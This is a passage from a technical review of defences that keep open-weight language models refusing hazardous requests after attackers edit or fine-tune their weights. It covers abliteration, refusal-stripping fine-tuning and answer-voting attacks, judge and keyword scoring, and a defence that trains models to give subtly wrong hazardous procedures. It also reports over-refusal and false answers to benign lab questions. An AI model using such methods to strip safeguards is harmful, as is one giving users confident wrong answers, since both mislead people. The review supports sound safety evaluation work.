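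Brugere and colleagues exclude fine-tuning because they treat it as a separate threat and because, they argue, it fails to tell the defences apart. The second reason is weak. If every defence scores about the same as no defence, the test can't rank them, but the result is very useful to somebody deciding whether to publish a model. They do say plainly that a defence that withstands their attacks may still fail against an attacker who fine-tunes.

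Russinovich excludes fine-tuning on verified correct answers because an attacker who has those already has what the defence is meant to withhold. That reason doesn't apply to further training that doesn't need verified answers, and he tests several kinds of it, all on Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, whether or not the answers were correct, left the fatal-flaw rate on prompts never used in training at 0.53 to 0.63, compared with less than 0.1 for undefended models after the same training.

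Fine-tuning on harmless material lowered the rate from 0.834 to 0.424 at the largest budget he tried. But the model's answers had become vaguer rather than more accurate, and the share of critical elements it stated correctly stayed at about 16 percent. Fine-tuning on informative data (the other stripped model's unchecked answers, mentioned earlier) cut the rate from 0.834 to 0.295.

That last attacker has no verified answers, so Russinovich's reason for the exclusion doesn't apply here. He reports this case as a serious limit on the defence, and quoting his main fatal-flaw rates without mentioning it would be a mistake.

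Whether the exclusion hides the easiest attack depends on the model. On an undefended model, abliteration usually takes less effort than fine-tuning, since it needs neither training nor harmful examples. Once a defence has blocked abliteration, the easiest method that still works on Llama-3.2-1B could well be 100 steps of fine-tuning, a small job for a model of that size. Weight edits aren't always quick either. In Brugere and colleagues' runs, the automated search took 4 to 21 times as long as the simple edit. To settle the question for a given defence, a tester would have to measure both attacks on the same defended model in the same units, such as hours of computing.

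Defences against fine-tuning have had the opposite gap. Kuo and colleagues note that before their work, nobody had tested two leading ones, TAR and SEAM, against abliteration or forced opening words. Each group of researchers had been testing its defence against the type of attack it was designed to block.

A developer can reasonably claim only that a defence survives weight edits. Even then, the developer should fine-tune both the original and the defended model on the same data, with a stated budget, and publish both models' harm scores next to the main result. Casper and colleagues consider fine-tuning tests necessary to assess the risks fully. To their knowledge, gpt-oss is the only open-weight model near the frontier whose developer has reported tests of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

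## Scoring what the attacked model says

Once an attack has passed its checks, the tester has hundreds of responses to grade. The cheapest method is to check them against a list of refusal phrases, and the most expensive is to have a specialist grade them. The methods measure different things, so a tester can't choose between them on budget alone.

| Instrument, cheapest first | Question it answers | What it can miss |
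|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | Does the response contain a stock refusal phrase? | Evasion without the phrase; full answers that carry a disclaimer |
| Refusal classifier | Did the model decline? | Whether an answer is harmful or any use |
| Harm classifier | How far does the response fulfil the request? | Whether a low score means refusal or gibberish; whether the content is true |
| Judge that checks critical elements | Would the answer fail as written? | Errors the judge doesn't recognise |
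| Human expert | The same, from professional knowledge | Answers the expert can't decide; anything outside a small sample |

### Kappa and where the usual figures come from

Young cites three figures for agreement with human labels: 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard, an open classifier that labels refusals and harmful responses, and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges. The unit is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

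κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers labelled 80 responses themselves and agreed with their harm judge on 91 percent. Taking chance agreement as 50 percent, they got (0.91 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.82. Their judge of refusals to harmless requests agreed with them on 79 percent of 104 responses, which gives 0.58.

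Chance agreement is much higher when nearly all items deserve the same label. *MUSE* (2026) reports that WildGuard and another judge agreed on 98.3 percent of 1,175 responses to direct requests, yet kappa was only 0.65, which implies chance agreement of about 95 percent. This often happens after an attack, because almost all responses from a model that has stopped refusing deserve the same label, and a detector that always reported "answered" would look accurate.

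Young's three figures most likely come from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals. It reports more than 80 percent agreement with human annotators for all its fine-tuned judges, and 83.8 percent for the best. *SORRY-Bench* calls this "almost perfect agreement" on Cohen's scale, so the percentages are probably kappas multiplied by 100. Two general-purpose safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-2-8B and MD-Judge, scored 40.8 and 37.2. The fine-tuned judges had trained on human-labelled responses to each of the benchmark's unsafe instructions. A figure of 0.81 therefore describes a judge scoring responses to instructions it saw in training, and a tester can't assume the same agreement for new prompts or for the unusual output of an edited model.

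WildGuard's agreement with human labels also varies with the material. For *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a human annotator who couldn't see its verdicts agreed with it on 525 of 540 responses, or 97.2 percent. That figure is raw agreement, so it can't be compared with a kappa of 0.61, and the responses came from models protected by jailbreak defences, not models whose weights an attacker had edited. In the human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), WildGuard labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant responses as refusals. This makes attacks look more successful, and defences that preserve refusals look weaker, than they are. Young notes that nobody has validated WildGuard against human labels on edited models.

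Human labels have limits too. Two experts labelled 700 responses for *GuidedBench* (2025) and agreed with each other on 93.4 percent of them. Agreement between each of three language-model judges and each expert ranged from 88.5 to 97.1 percent. When a judge disagrees with an expert about as often as another expert would, a disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong.

### Keyword counts on edited models

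Keyword matching takes almost no compute, so automated attack tools use it to guide their search. Young predicted that it would undercount refusals on edited models, since an edit might remove the stock phrases without making the model's answers helpful. Young cites an unreviewed practitioner report in which keyword matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts, while a language-model judge found more than 33.

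The prediction failed. Across 42 edited models, the refusal rate from keyword counts on the first 100 tokens of each response was on average only 0.5 percentage points higher than WildGuard's. This average was small because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. On individual models, the two measures differed by an average of 7.0 points, and the difference was statistically significant in 25 of the 42. A tester using keyword counts to compare two defences whose refusal rates are five points apart could rank them in the wrong order.

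Keyword matching did worse on average when it read more of the response. Over full responses of up to 512 tokens, it counted 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard, because disclaimers often appear late in long answers that WildGuard labels as compliance.

Agreement between full-response keyword labels and WildGuard also fell after editing. The two disagreed on 8 percent of responses from the original models, with a kappa of 0.73, and on 28 percent from the edited models in Young's main study, with a kappa of 0.40. It helps to report both numbers because a lower disagreement rate can come with a lower kappa. On eight stripped models published by other people, disagreement was only 21 percent, but kappa was 0.18, partly because WildGuard found refusals in just 6.4 percent of responses.

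Brugere and colleagues ran a keyword matcher and a language-model judge on the responses of two defended versions of Llama-3.2-1B to 500 harmful prompts. They then settled each disagreement between the matcher and the judge by hand.

| Defence | Disagreements | Judge wrong | Keywords wrong | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 54 | 41 | 12 | 1 |
| ART | 180 | 0 | 173 | 7 |

On INSEP the judge was usually the one that was wrong, and it labelled 37 harmful answers as refusals. On ART the keyword matcher missed 163 evasive replies, in which the model claimed not to understand the request. So neither detector was better for both defences. The judge's 37 errors didn't lower INSEP's harm score, because a separate classifier measures harm and the refusal judge measures over-refusal.

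An evasive reply may not be a refusal. Brugere and colleagues tested whether the ART model would comply after an evasive reply if they asked it to continue or repeated the request. None of the 163 second replies was harmful, and 159 were identical to the first, so the evasion looks more like damage to the model than caution.

Other comparisons also give no fixed ranking of instruments. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) scores instruments by F1, which is 1 only if an instrument finds every successful jailbreak and raises no false alarms. On human-labelled responses from HarmBench, simply matching opening phrases scored 0.74, while a much more elaborate method scored between 0.54 and 0.79. On StrongREJECT, a plain language-model judge scored between 0.07 and 0.58, depending on the model used.

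Two scoring methods can agree and both be wrong. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), human reviewers overrode the shared verdict of a keyword matcher and a language-model judge in 37 of 188 audited cases. Those cases had been flagged as difficult, so the 20 percent error rate isn't typical, but it shows that people need to read some responses even when the methods agree. Young recommends having people label about 100 disagreements for each pair of models compared, plus 50 responses on which the methods agree. If the true error rate among the disagreements is near 10 percent, 100 labels are enough to estimate it to within about 6 percentage points.

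A judge and the model it scores can make the same errors if they share training data. WildGuard and the OLMo models come from the same developer, and OLMo's training data includes about 50,000 prompts from the collection used to train WildGuard. Young therefore checked the OLMo result with a second judge. After direction-based attacks, the newer model refused more often than the older one, by 32.3 points according to the second judge and 36.9 according to WildGuard, so the finding didn't depend on WildGuard's connection to OLMo.

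Even a perfect refusal label doesn't measure harm. In Young's main study, another classifier labelled as harmful 75.1 percent of the responses that WildGuard didn't count as refusals. The rest were neither refusals nor harmful by those labels, so a tester who assumed that every non-refusal helped the attacker would have overstated the damage.

### When broken output passes as safe

A harm classifier rates how far a response fulfils the request, rather than only whether it is a refusal. Brugere and colleagues use a small fine-tuned model published with StrongREJECT. This model gives low scores to clear refusals, repetition, answers to a different question, and replies that become nonsensical.

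They therefore have a separate judge answer three yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it refuses, whether it is coherent (well formed and free of loops and gibberish), and whether it is direct (tries to answer this request). Two replies to fairly innocent prompts illustrate coherence and directness. Asked for help with a provocative blog headline, a model defended with ART replied in good English that it wasn't sure what the user meant, which is coherent but not direct. A model defended with AMRA, which disguises the refusal signal under random aliases, answered a question about a prank document by starting to number documents. That reply is neither coherent nor direct.

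Three of the lowest harm scores in their evaluation, two of them mentioned earlier, belong to models with faults of this kind:

| Defence and model | Mean harm | What else the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training (LAT), Llama-3.2-1B | 0.003 | Refused about 86 percent of harmless prompts; 27 percent of replies direct |
| AMRA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.007 | 17 percent of replies direct |
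| Representation rerouting (RR), Mistral-7B | 0.011 | 62 percent of replies coherent |

A defence that degrades the model can look outstanding when scored on harm alone. On six of the eight models tested, at least one rival defence had a lower harm score than INSEP, and Brugere and colleagues report that in every case the rival had degraded the model. Adding only a general-knowledge test doesn't reliably reveal such damage. When they removed the part of INSEP's training that preserves helpful answers, the resulting model often became incoherent and refused too much, but it would still have ranked fourth of the eight variants they compared on harm and general knowledge alone.

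Testers also need a rule for responses that are too broken to judge. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* first checks every response for coherence, and excludes responses with no verdict instead of counting them as compliance. Exclusion is reasonable if it is rare, but testers should report how many responses they excluded for each version of the model. If an attack turns a third of a model's responses into gibberish, the other two thirds don't fairly represent what the attacker gets.

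### What a single product hides

Brugere and colleagues combine these measures in the product described earlier, which they call a composite score:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU ÷ MMLU of the original)

MMLU is accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The third factor gives no bonus for knowing more than the original did.

On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP's harm scores under the five attacks were 0.056, 0.052, 0.076, 0.171 and 0.022. Their mean is 0.0754. Coherence was 1.000, directness 0.995 and one minus over-refusal 0.936, so the last of these becomes the second factor. MMLU was 0.783, against 0.782 for the original, and the third factor is therefore 1:

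(1 − 0.0754) × 0.936 × 1 = 0.865

The published score is 0.864, because Brugere and colleagues compute a composite for each of three training runs and then average. The same arithmetic for three other versions of the model gives:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Mean harm | Weakest behaviour | Knowledge kept | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.075 | 0.936 | 1.00 | 0.865 |
| Undefended | 0.504 | 0.949 | 1.00 | 0.470 |
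| RR | 0.517 | 0.950 | 1.00 | 0.459 |
| AMRA | 0.063 | 0.527 | 0.85 | 0.419 |

The composite works as intended for AMRA, which has the lowest harm in the table but also the lowest composite, because barely half of its replies are direct. The model is hard to misuse but not very useful for anything else. RR gets a similar composite for the opposite reason. Its model remains useful, but an attacker can make it harmful as easily as the undefended one. A developer would need to fix different problems in each, and the final column doesn't show which.

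The composite scale is also easy to misread. A model with no defence scores 0.470, so a score of 0.5 is almost no improvement. Readers need to see the undefended model's score beside every other score.

Multiplying the two factors fixes how much safety can be traded for usefulness, and nobody has justified that rate. A defence with a harm score of 0.30 and otherwise flawless behaviour scores 0.70, as does one with a harm score of 0.05 that refuses 26 percent of harmless prompts. Most people would not consider these equally good in a model that might help somebody build a weapon, and their preference would depend on the hazard. The first factor also uses mean harm, which has the drawback explained earlier. LAT's composite on this model is 0.533 with the mean and 0.114 with the worst attack.

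A table of the separate measures addresses this problem better than an improved formula would. The composite score is useful for catching broken models in a long list of candidates, but a developer deciding whether to publish a candidate should read its separate scores.

### Judging whether an answer would work

Neither the harm score nor the composite checks whether an answer is true, so both are the wrong measure for a defence that lets the attacked model answer but corrupts the content. Russinovich demonstrated this by grading the same responses with StrongREJECT's published grader, which rates how good they look to an attacker, and with his own judge, which looks for fatal flaws. The figures below cover 50 StrongREJECT prompts in or near the chemical, biological and explosive categories, with two answers to each.

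| Model | Apparent quality: attacked original | Apparent quality: attacked defended | Fatal flaws: attacked original | Fatal flaws: attacked defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| gemma-4-31B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.57 |

Measured by apparent quality, the defence had little effect on Qwen3-14B and made Qwen3.5-27B more attractive to an attacker. The fatal-flaw rates show a large effect on all three models.

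Russinovich's judge is a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1. It identifies three to seven critical elements in a procedure, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of two steps. It then checks each one and bases the verdict on the weakest. An average would be misleading because one wrong element can ruin the whole procedure. A bread recipe with the right flour, oven temperature and baking time would score three out of four, but if it says to mix the yeast with boiling water, the loaf won't rise.

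An answer has a fatal flaw if the procedure fails as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. Such an answer can still be dangerous, because someone who follows a wrong procedure can get hurt, or hurt others, in ways the correct one would have avoided. In an audit of 448 answers, Russinovich found that 6.9 percent of those from defended models might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3 percent of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

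A non-fatal verdict means only that the judge found no flaw serious enough to count as fatal, so the answer may still be wrong. In one test of the original Qwen3-14B after an attack, 20.4 percent of answers had a fatal flaw, but only 15.4 percent met the stricter standard for being fully usable, which requires every listed element to be right. Roughly two thirds fell in between. Some of those are vague or incomplete, and some may be correct but use a different method, since the stricter standard compares each answer with a single reference procedure.

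Many benchmarks instead use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. FORTRESS, a set of expert-written prompts about national-security hazards, has a rubric for each prompt. A grader using this kind of rubric checks whether the answer gives a temperature, for instance, but not whether the temperature is correct. Russinovich ran 179 FORTRESS prompts on six models, and his defence made no difference to the scores.

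He then tested the rubric itself by taking high-scoring answers from attacked originals, falsifying them mechanically and having them graded again. None of the 24 falsified answers lost any credit. With so few answers, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 12 percent, but even that is too low to evaluate a defence built on planted errors. The flat FORTRESS scores are therefore not evidence that the defence failed, and a drop would not have been evidence that it worked.

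### What the expert changed

The fatal-flaw judge must be able to detect plausible errors in chemistry and biology. To test this, Russinovich had a specialist in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards relabel 140 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample had similar numbers of fatal and non-fatal verdicts. Russinovich excluded the 39 answers that the specialist couldn't decide on.

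On the remaining 101, the expert and the judge agreed 72.3 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.45. The expert confirmed 85.7 percent of the judge's fatal verdicts but overturned 40.4 percent of its non-fatal ones, so the judge missed many fatal flaws.

That sounds like good news for the defence, since the true fatal-flaw rate must be higher than the judge reports wherever non-fatal verdicts are common. They are most common for the attacked original, however, so the correction raises the undefended floor most. If F is the judge's fatal-flaw rate, the expected rate by the expert's standard is:

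0.857 × F + 0.404 × (1 − F) = 0.404 + 0.453 × F

Subtracting one version's rate from the other's cancels the constant. What remains is the judge's difference multiplied by 0.857 − 0.404 = 0.453. For Qwen3-14B:

| Version | Judge's rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked original | 0.186 | 0.488 |
| Attacked defended | 0.899 | 0.811 |
| Difference | 0.713 | 0.323 |

The defence still has a substantial effect, but it is less than half as large as the judge's scores indicated. By the expert's standard, nearly half of the undefended model's answers would fail. The same factor reduces the difference for gpt-oss-20b from 0.274 to 0.124, and for gemma-4-31B from 0.839 to 0.380.

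These corrected figures are rough, and they rest on one expert's judgement. The 95 percent intervals for the two audit rates run from 73 to 93 percent and from 28 to 54 percent. The difference for Qwen3-14B would be about 0.14 with both rates at the least favourable ends of their intervals, and about 0.46 with both at the most favourable ends.

The correction assumes the judge's verdicts are equally reliable for both versions of the model. Russinovich himself warns against relying on this assumption. Of the answers the expert considered fatally flawed, the judge missed 17 of 22 from undefended models but only 6 of 39 from defended ones.

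Those counts are weaker evidence against the correction than they look. A judge gives the undefended model many more non-fatal verdicts, so it has more chances to miss a flaw in that model's answers. If its verdicts were equally reliable for both versions, the corrected figures for Qwen3-14B imply that it would miss about 67 percent of the flawed answers from the undefended model after the attack and 5 percent of those from the defended model after the attack. The observed rates of 77 and 15 percent are not far from that. To test the assumption of equal reliability properly, Russinovich would have to report, for each version, the share of each kind of verdict that the expert overturned.

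A more basic reason to doubt it is that the second stage of training rewards answers that a judge has called fatally flawed, so a model could learn to write answers that get this verdict even when they don't deserve it. The high confirmation rate suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale.

A blinded comparison of paired answers on Qwen3-14B doesn't need the correction. The expert found a fatal flaw only in the defended model's answer in 22 pairs, and only in the undefended model's answer in 6. A split that uneven would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004), but when Russinovich counted only first-seen answers, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.28). The evidence that the defence makes fatal flaws more common is fairly secure, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

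Additional automated judges provide limited extra evidence. Using the same rubric, GPT-5.5 confirmed 78 of the first judge's 85 fatal verdicts and was stricter in 42 of the 49 cases where the two disagreed. These results, like the expert's, suggest that the first judge misses flaws. But a stricter judge can raise the rate for both versions without widening the gap between them, and both of these judges come from OpenAI. Russinovich tried twice to use judges from Anthropic's Claude Opus family, but their safety systems refused so many answers that only 64 percent received a verdict in one attempt and 42 percent in the other, below his minimum of 80 percent. The missing verdicts were concentrated in the worst material, so the remaining ones were not representative.

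### One answer or sixty-four

All the rates so far describe single answers. Voting across many answers, as described earlier, helps an attacker when the errors vary but not when the same error keeps recurring, and the fatal-flaw rate can be identical in both cases. Suppose 70 percent of answers get a given element wrong. If no single wrong value appears in more than 10 percent of answers, the correct value, at 30 percent, is the most common and wins the vote. If one wrong value appears in 50 percent of answers, that value wins instead.

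Russinovich measured how often combining 64 answers produced a procedure with every critical element right, on 24 prompts per model:

| Attacked defended model | Fatal-flaw rate, single answers | Complete procedure from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.899 | 8.3% |
| gemma-4-31B | 0.857 | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.508 | 62.5% |

Russinovich calls the result on Qwen3.5-27B an important failure of the defence. The figure for Qwen3-14B is uncertain because it is based on only 24 prompts, and its 95 percent interval extends to 20.8 percent.

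He also examined an attacker who trusts only decisive votes. On the full set of 74 validation prompts for Qwen3-14B, 15 votes were decisive, and ten of the resulting procedures contained a false critical element. The attacked original gave correct results in 98 percent of such cases. The errors on Qwen3-14B repeat often enough to mislead a careful attacker. On gemma-4-31B, three of five decisive results were correct, but five results are too few to establish much. On Qwen3.5-27B, all 13 were correct.

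An attacker who could check every proposed value but not supply missing ones would get a complete procedure on 41.7 percent of the Qwen3-14B prompts. One reason the rate isn't higher is that 20 of the 100 critical elements appeared correctly in none of the 64 answers.

The voting test counts only if it can rebuild at least half of the procedures and recover at least 60 percent of the critical elements from the attacked original model's answers. Without this condition, a failure to recover anything from the defended model might show only that the method doesn't work on that model's answers.

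gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3.8-27B failed the check. The 37.5 percent result for Qwen3.5-122B is only exploratory because of the human regrading described earlier. Of the seven models that met the pass marks, only the three in the table have a valid result for repeated sampling. The other four models' resistance to this attacker is unknown, and a developer shouldn't count a missing result as a success.

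The test can undercount what a model knows because it compares every answer with a single reference procedure. A capable model may know several procedures that achieve the same result, and an answer that mixes elements from them looks like a failure. Russinovich audited elements that the test had counted as not recovered from the reference models, and found that about 40 percent belonged to a coherent alternative. The recovery rates, including the 8.3 percent for Qwen3-14B, are therefore lower bounds.

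He also ran a test in which the attacker asks about each critical element separately. The undefended model failed the minimum standard for that test too, so he reports the test as invalid. It is still unknown whether such questions would get around the defence.

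## Checking that refusals and general ability are preserved

A defended model can score well after an attack simply because training broke it. It can also resist the attack but be less useful to ordinary users than the original. Testers can tell these cases apart with two comparisons among the four versions of the model.

Comparing the original and defended models before any attack shows how much the defence degrades the model for people who use it as released. Comparing the two models after the same attack shows whether the defended model produces less harmful output only because it has lost general ability. Attacks also reduce general ability, but usually only slightly. Across 42 edited models, Young found that average scores on five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. So if the attacked defended model scores 20 points below the attacked original, the defence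 is probably the cause.

| Defended, compared with original | Attacked defended, compared with attacked original | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About as able | About as able | Any fall in harm comes from the defence itself |
| Worse | Worse | The defence damaged the model for everyone |
| About as able | Worse | The model breaks when someone edits it |
| Worse | About as able | The attack undid a cost of the defence, such as excessive caution |

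The case in the last row could realistically occur, because refusals of harmless prompts fell in 41 of Young's 42 edited models. A tester who measured over-refusal only after the attack could miss that the defence had made the released model much too cautious.

The third row is harder to judge. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after fine-tuning, accuracy on other subjects was also low. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful after tampering is the attacker's problem. This is reasonable if the aim is to deny attackers a working model, but the developer should then claim that the model breaks under attack, not that its refusals survive. The loss of accuracy is also bad for people who modify the model for harmless reasons.

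### What to measure

No single benchmark covers everything that a defence might damage.

| Test | What it measures | Damage it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Share refused before any attack | Training weakened the original refusals |
| XSTest, OR-Bench | Refusal of harmless prompts that look dangerous | The model turns ordinary users away |
| Coherence and directness | Whether replies are well formed and address the request | Loops, gibberish, evasion |
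| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions across many subjects | Lost general knowledge |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems with several steps | Weaker reasoning |
| IFEval | Instructions whose fulfilment a program can check | Ignored instructions |
| Code generation | Whether programs the model writes work | Errors in long, exact output |
| BioProBench | Questions about biological laboratory protocols | False answers spreading to legitimate science |
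| WMDP | Multiple-choice questions related to hazardous knowledge | Knowledge lost by a defence that was meant to keep it |

Russinovich uses most of these tests, but neither he nor Brugere and colleagues report testing code generation. This is an important gap because many people download open-weight models to write software.

A limit on how far the refusal rate may fall below the original model's is more informative than a fixed minimum. Russinovich's minimum is 0.85, so if the original model refused every hazardous request, the defended version could answer 15 percent of them and still pass. In his tests, though, all eight defended models stayed within 0.02 of their originals. GLM-4.5-Air had the lowest rate, 0.912, compared with 0.931 for its original.

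A defence can increase over-refusal much more in one model than in another. In tests by Brugere and colleagues, INSEP raised over-refusal from 5.5 to 6.0 percent on Mistral-7B but from 10.3 to 21.7 percent on Phi-4. A developer who had tested only Mistral-7B would have thought the defence barely affected over-refusal.

### The registered checks on eight models

Russinovich's three registered checks on the unattacked defended models gave these results:

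| Model | Refusal of harmful prompts | Rise in benign denial | GSM8K accuracy, original → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.997 | 0.066 | 0.90 → 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.88 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.997 | 0.085 | 0.972 → 0.962 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.000 | 0.031 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.000 | 0.006 | 0.942 → 0.936 |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.000 | 0.016 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.912 | 0.015 | 0.936 → 0.930 |
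| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.000 | 0.085 | 0.90 → 0.93 |

Every model passes all three checks on its point estimates. The denial score is a judge's rating from 0 to 10, which Russinovich rescales to 0 to 1, so a rise of 0.085 does not necessarily mean that the model refuses 8.5 percent more harmless requests.

Benign denial rose most in one model family, by 0.066 to 0.092 on the three Qwen3.5 models and their successor, Qwen3.8-27B. It rose by no more than 0.031 on the other four models.

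The 95 percent intervals for Qwen3.5-122B (0.059 to 0.111) and Qwen3.8-27B (0.058 to 0.112) both include the limit of 0.10. Both intervals are well above zero, so the defence almost certainly made these models less helpful on benign prompts, but it is uncertain whether the loss is within the limit. If the estimate for Qwen3.5-122B stayed at 0.085, bringing its whole interval below 0.10 would take about three times as many prompts.

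Qwen3.5-27B had a larger rise, 0.092, but Russinovich gives no interval for it and doesn't list it among the uncertain passes. An interval as wide as the other two would also cross the limit.

His selection rule adds to the doubt because it picks the version with the highest fatal-flaw rate among those within the limit. If further training raises both the fatal-flaw rate and benign denial, the rule favours versions close to the limit, including some that are under it only by luck. On Qwen3.5-122B, benign denial reached 0.118 after the next round of training, which was over the limit. Measuring benign denial again on new harmless prompts would remove this bias.

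### Wrong answers to legitimate questions

A defence that trains a model to give false answers could also make it less truthful on harmless questions. In an early version of the marker experiment described above, Russinovich trained some models without either of the two terms that preserve refusals and benign behaviour. Before any attack, these models gave the marker on all 64 trained prompts, while models trained with at least one of the terms gave it on none.

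He also looked for false answers in the unattacked defended Qwen3-14B by using jailbreaks to get past its refusals. The model refused only 1.7 percent of the jailbreak requests, and 18.6 percent of its answers were fatally flawed, compared with 20.0 percent for the original model. On this model, jailbreaks did not bring out the trained false answers.

Harmless laboratory questions gave a less reassuring result. Russinovich put 1,200 BioProBench questions to seven of the eight defended models, all but Qwen3.8-27B. He withheld the multiple-choice options so that the models had to state a value themselves. This let him distinguish specific wrong values from refusals to give any value, which matters because a user may well act on a wrong value but can notice when one is missing.

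Across the unattacked models, the share of correct answers fell by an average of 1.0 percentage point when each model answered once and 1.4 points when it answered eight times. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B showed no change in correct answers or wrong values. But on gpt-oss-20b, the rate of specific wrong values rose by 5.3 points with one answer and 4.4 points with eight, or about one more wrong value for every 20 questions.

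On the registered checks, gpt-oss-20b looks like one of the least affected models. It refused every harmful prompt, lost 0.6 points on GSM8K and had the smallest rise in benign denial of the eight models. None of those checks tests whether answers to harmless scientific questions are true. Russinovich discloses a loss of truthfulness on such questions but says his registered limit doesn't cover it, so the model still counts as a pass.

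Other models had smaller losses. GLM-4.5-Air gave 3.0 points fewer correct answers and 2.9 points more wrong values when it answered eight times, but showed no change when it answered once. Qwen3-14B lost 4.2 points of accuracy with one answer and 1.9 with eight, and its increase in wrong values with eight answers was indistinguishable from zero. Russinovich also reports that fatal fabrications on benign prompts rose by 0.04 overall and by as much as 0.10.

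The losses were larger after an attack. On gpt-oss-20b, correct protocol answers fell by 9.8 points compared with the attacked original, and specific wrong values rose by 6.2 points. Some people use stripped models for harmless work because they find refusals annoying, and they may not know that their copy descends from a defended model. Russinovich therefore treats warning later users as a condition of releasing any such model.

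A developer of this kind of defence should limit how many additional wrong values the model gives in the nearest legitimate field. Otherwise, the developer can pass by making the model give confident wrong answers instead of the refusals that the denial check is designed to detect.

### WMDP as a control

Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to make models worse at WMDP questions, so a low score was a success. Before any attack, TAR had reduced accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 70.5 to 28.1 percent, close to the 25 percent a model would get by guessing.

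For Fool's Gold, a fall in WMDP accuracy would be a warning sign, because the defence is supposed to change an attacked model's answers while leaving its knowledge in place. If accuracy fell sharply, the false answers might come from lost knowledge, and the model would probably also be less useful to legitimate users in chemistry and biology. Russinovich found no fall larger than chance could explain, and the largest changes were increases.

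The control has two weaknesses. First, a model can recognise the right option in a list but still give a wrong value when it has to write one, so WMDP can't replace BioProBench. Second, the sample for gpt-oss-20b was only 200 questions. At around 70 percent accuracy, an unpaired comparison would be uncertain by about 9 points, so the control could miss a moderate loss of knowledge in the model with the worst protocol results.

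### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

On a sample of 456 questions, gpt-oss-20b's MMLU accuracy was 2.7 points lower after the defence, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 2.2. The drop is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a loss that many users would notice.

A significance test checks whether the data rule out zero loss of ability. With few questions, the data rule out very little, so a developer can get "no significant drop" by running a small test. To show that ability is preserved, the developer has to rule out a loss large enough to matter. Before the test, the developer therefore has to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will accept. The defended model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin.

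Russinovich's limit of 2 points on GSM8K could serve as such a margin, but he applies it to the point estimate. Suppose that the original and the defended model both have a true accuracy of 90 percent and that each answers a separate set of 100 questions. The 95 percent interval for the difference extends this far on either side:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.083

That is 8.3 points, about four times the margin. With all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, it falls to about 2.3 points, still slightly too wide.

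Testers can do much better by giving both versions the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, then add nothing to the difference. Only the questions on which exactly one version is right matter. If these make up a share d of n questions, and gains and losses balance, the interval extends on either side by about:

1.96 × √(d ÷ n)

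If two models each had 90 percent accuracy and their mistakes were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on 18 percent of questions. A defended model usually gets most of the same questions right and wrong as the original, so the figure should be lower. The table assumes 5 percent.

| Questions | Unpaired uncertainty | Paired uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.3 points | ±4.4 points |
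| 500 | ±3.7 points | ±2.0 points |
| 1,319 | ±2.3 points | ±1.2 points |

Even with pairing, 500 questions would be too few for a reliable test. A defended model that had lost nothing would pass only about half the time, because its measured loss is equally likely to be above or below zero. The tester would need about 980 questions to give it an 80 percent chance of passing.

Russinovich used 100 GSM8K questions for gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, and 500 for GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3.5-122B. Accuracy on Qwen3.5-122B fell by one point, a net loss of five questions. If the defended model lost five correct answers and gained none, the paired interval would reach a loss of 1.9 points and the model would just pass. If it lost ten and gained five, the interval would reach a loss of 2.5 points and the model would fail. The accuracy scores would be the same in both cases, so developers should also publish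 how many answers changed in each direction.

These results do not suggest that Fool's Gold damages mathematical ability. Accuracy rose on three models, by as much as 4 points on Qwen3.5-27B, a rise that is probably mostly noise. Noise of that size could also hide a real loss of more than 2 points.

Excluding prompts can weaken a paired test. For gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich compared the original and defended models' IFEval results on the 356 of 541 prompts for which both produced text in the final-answer part of the output. If the defended model failed to reach a final answer more often than the original, the comparison would leave out those failures. A tester should report the number of missing answers for each model and repeat the calculation, counting each missing answer as wrong.

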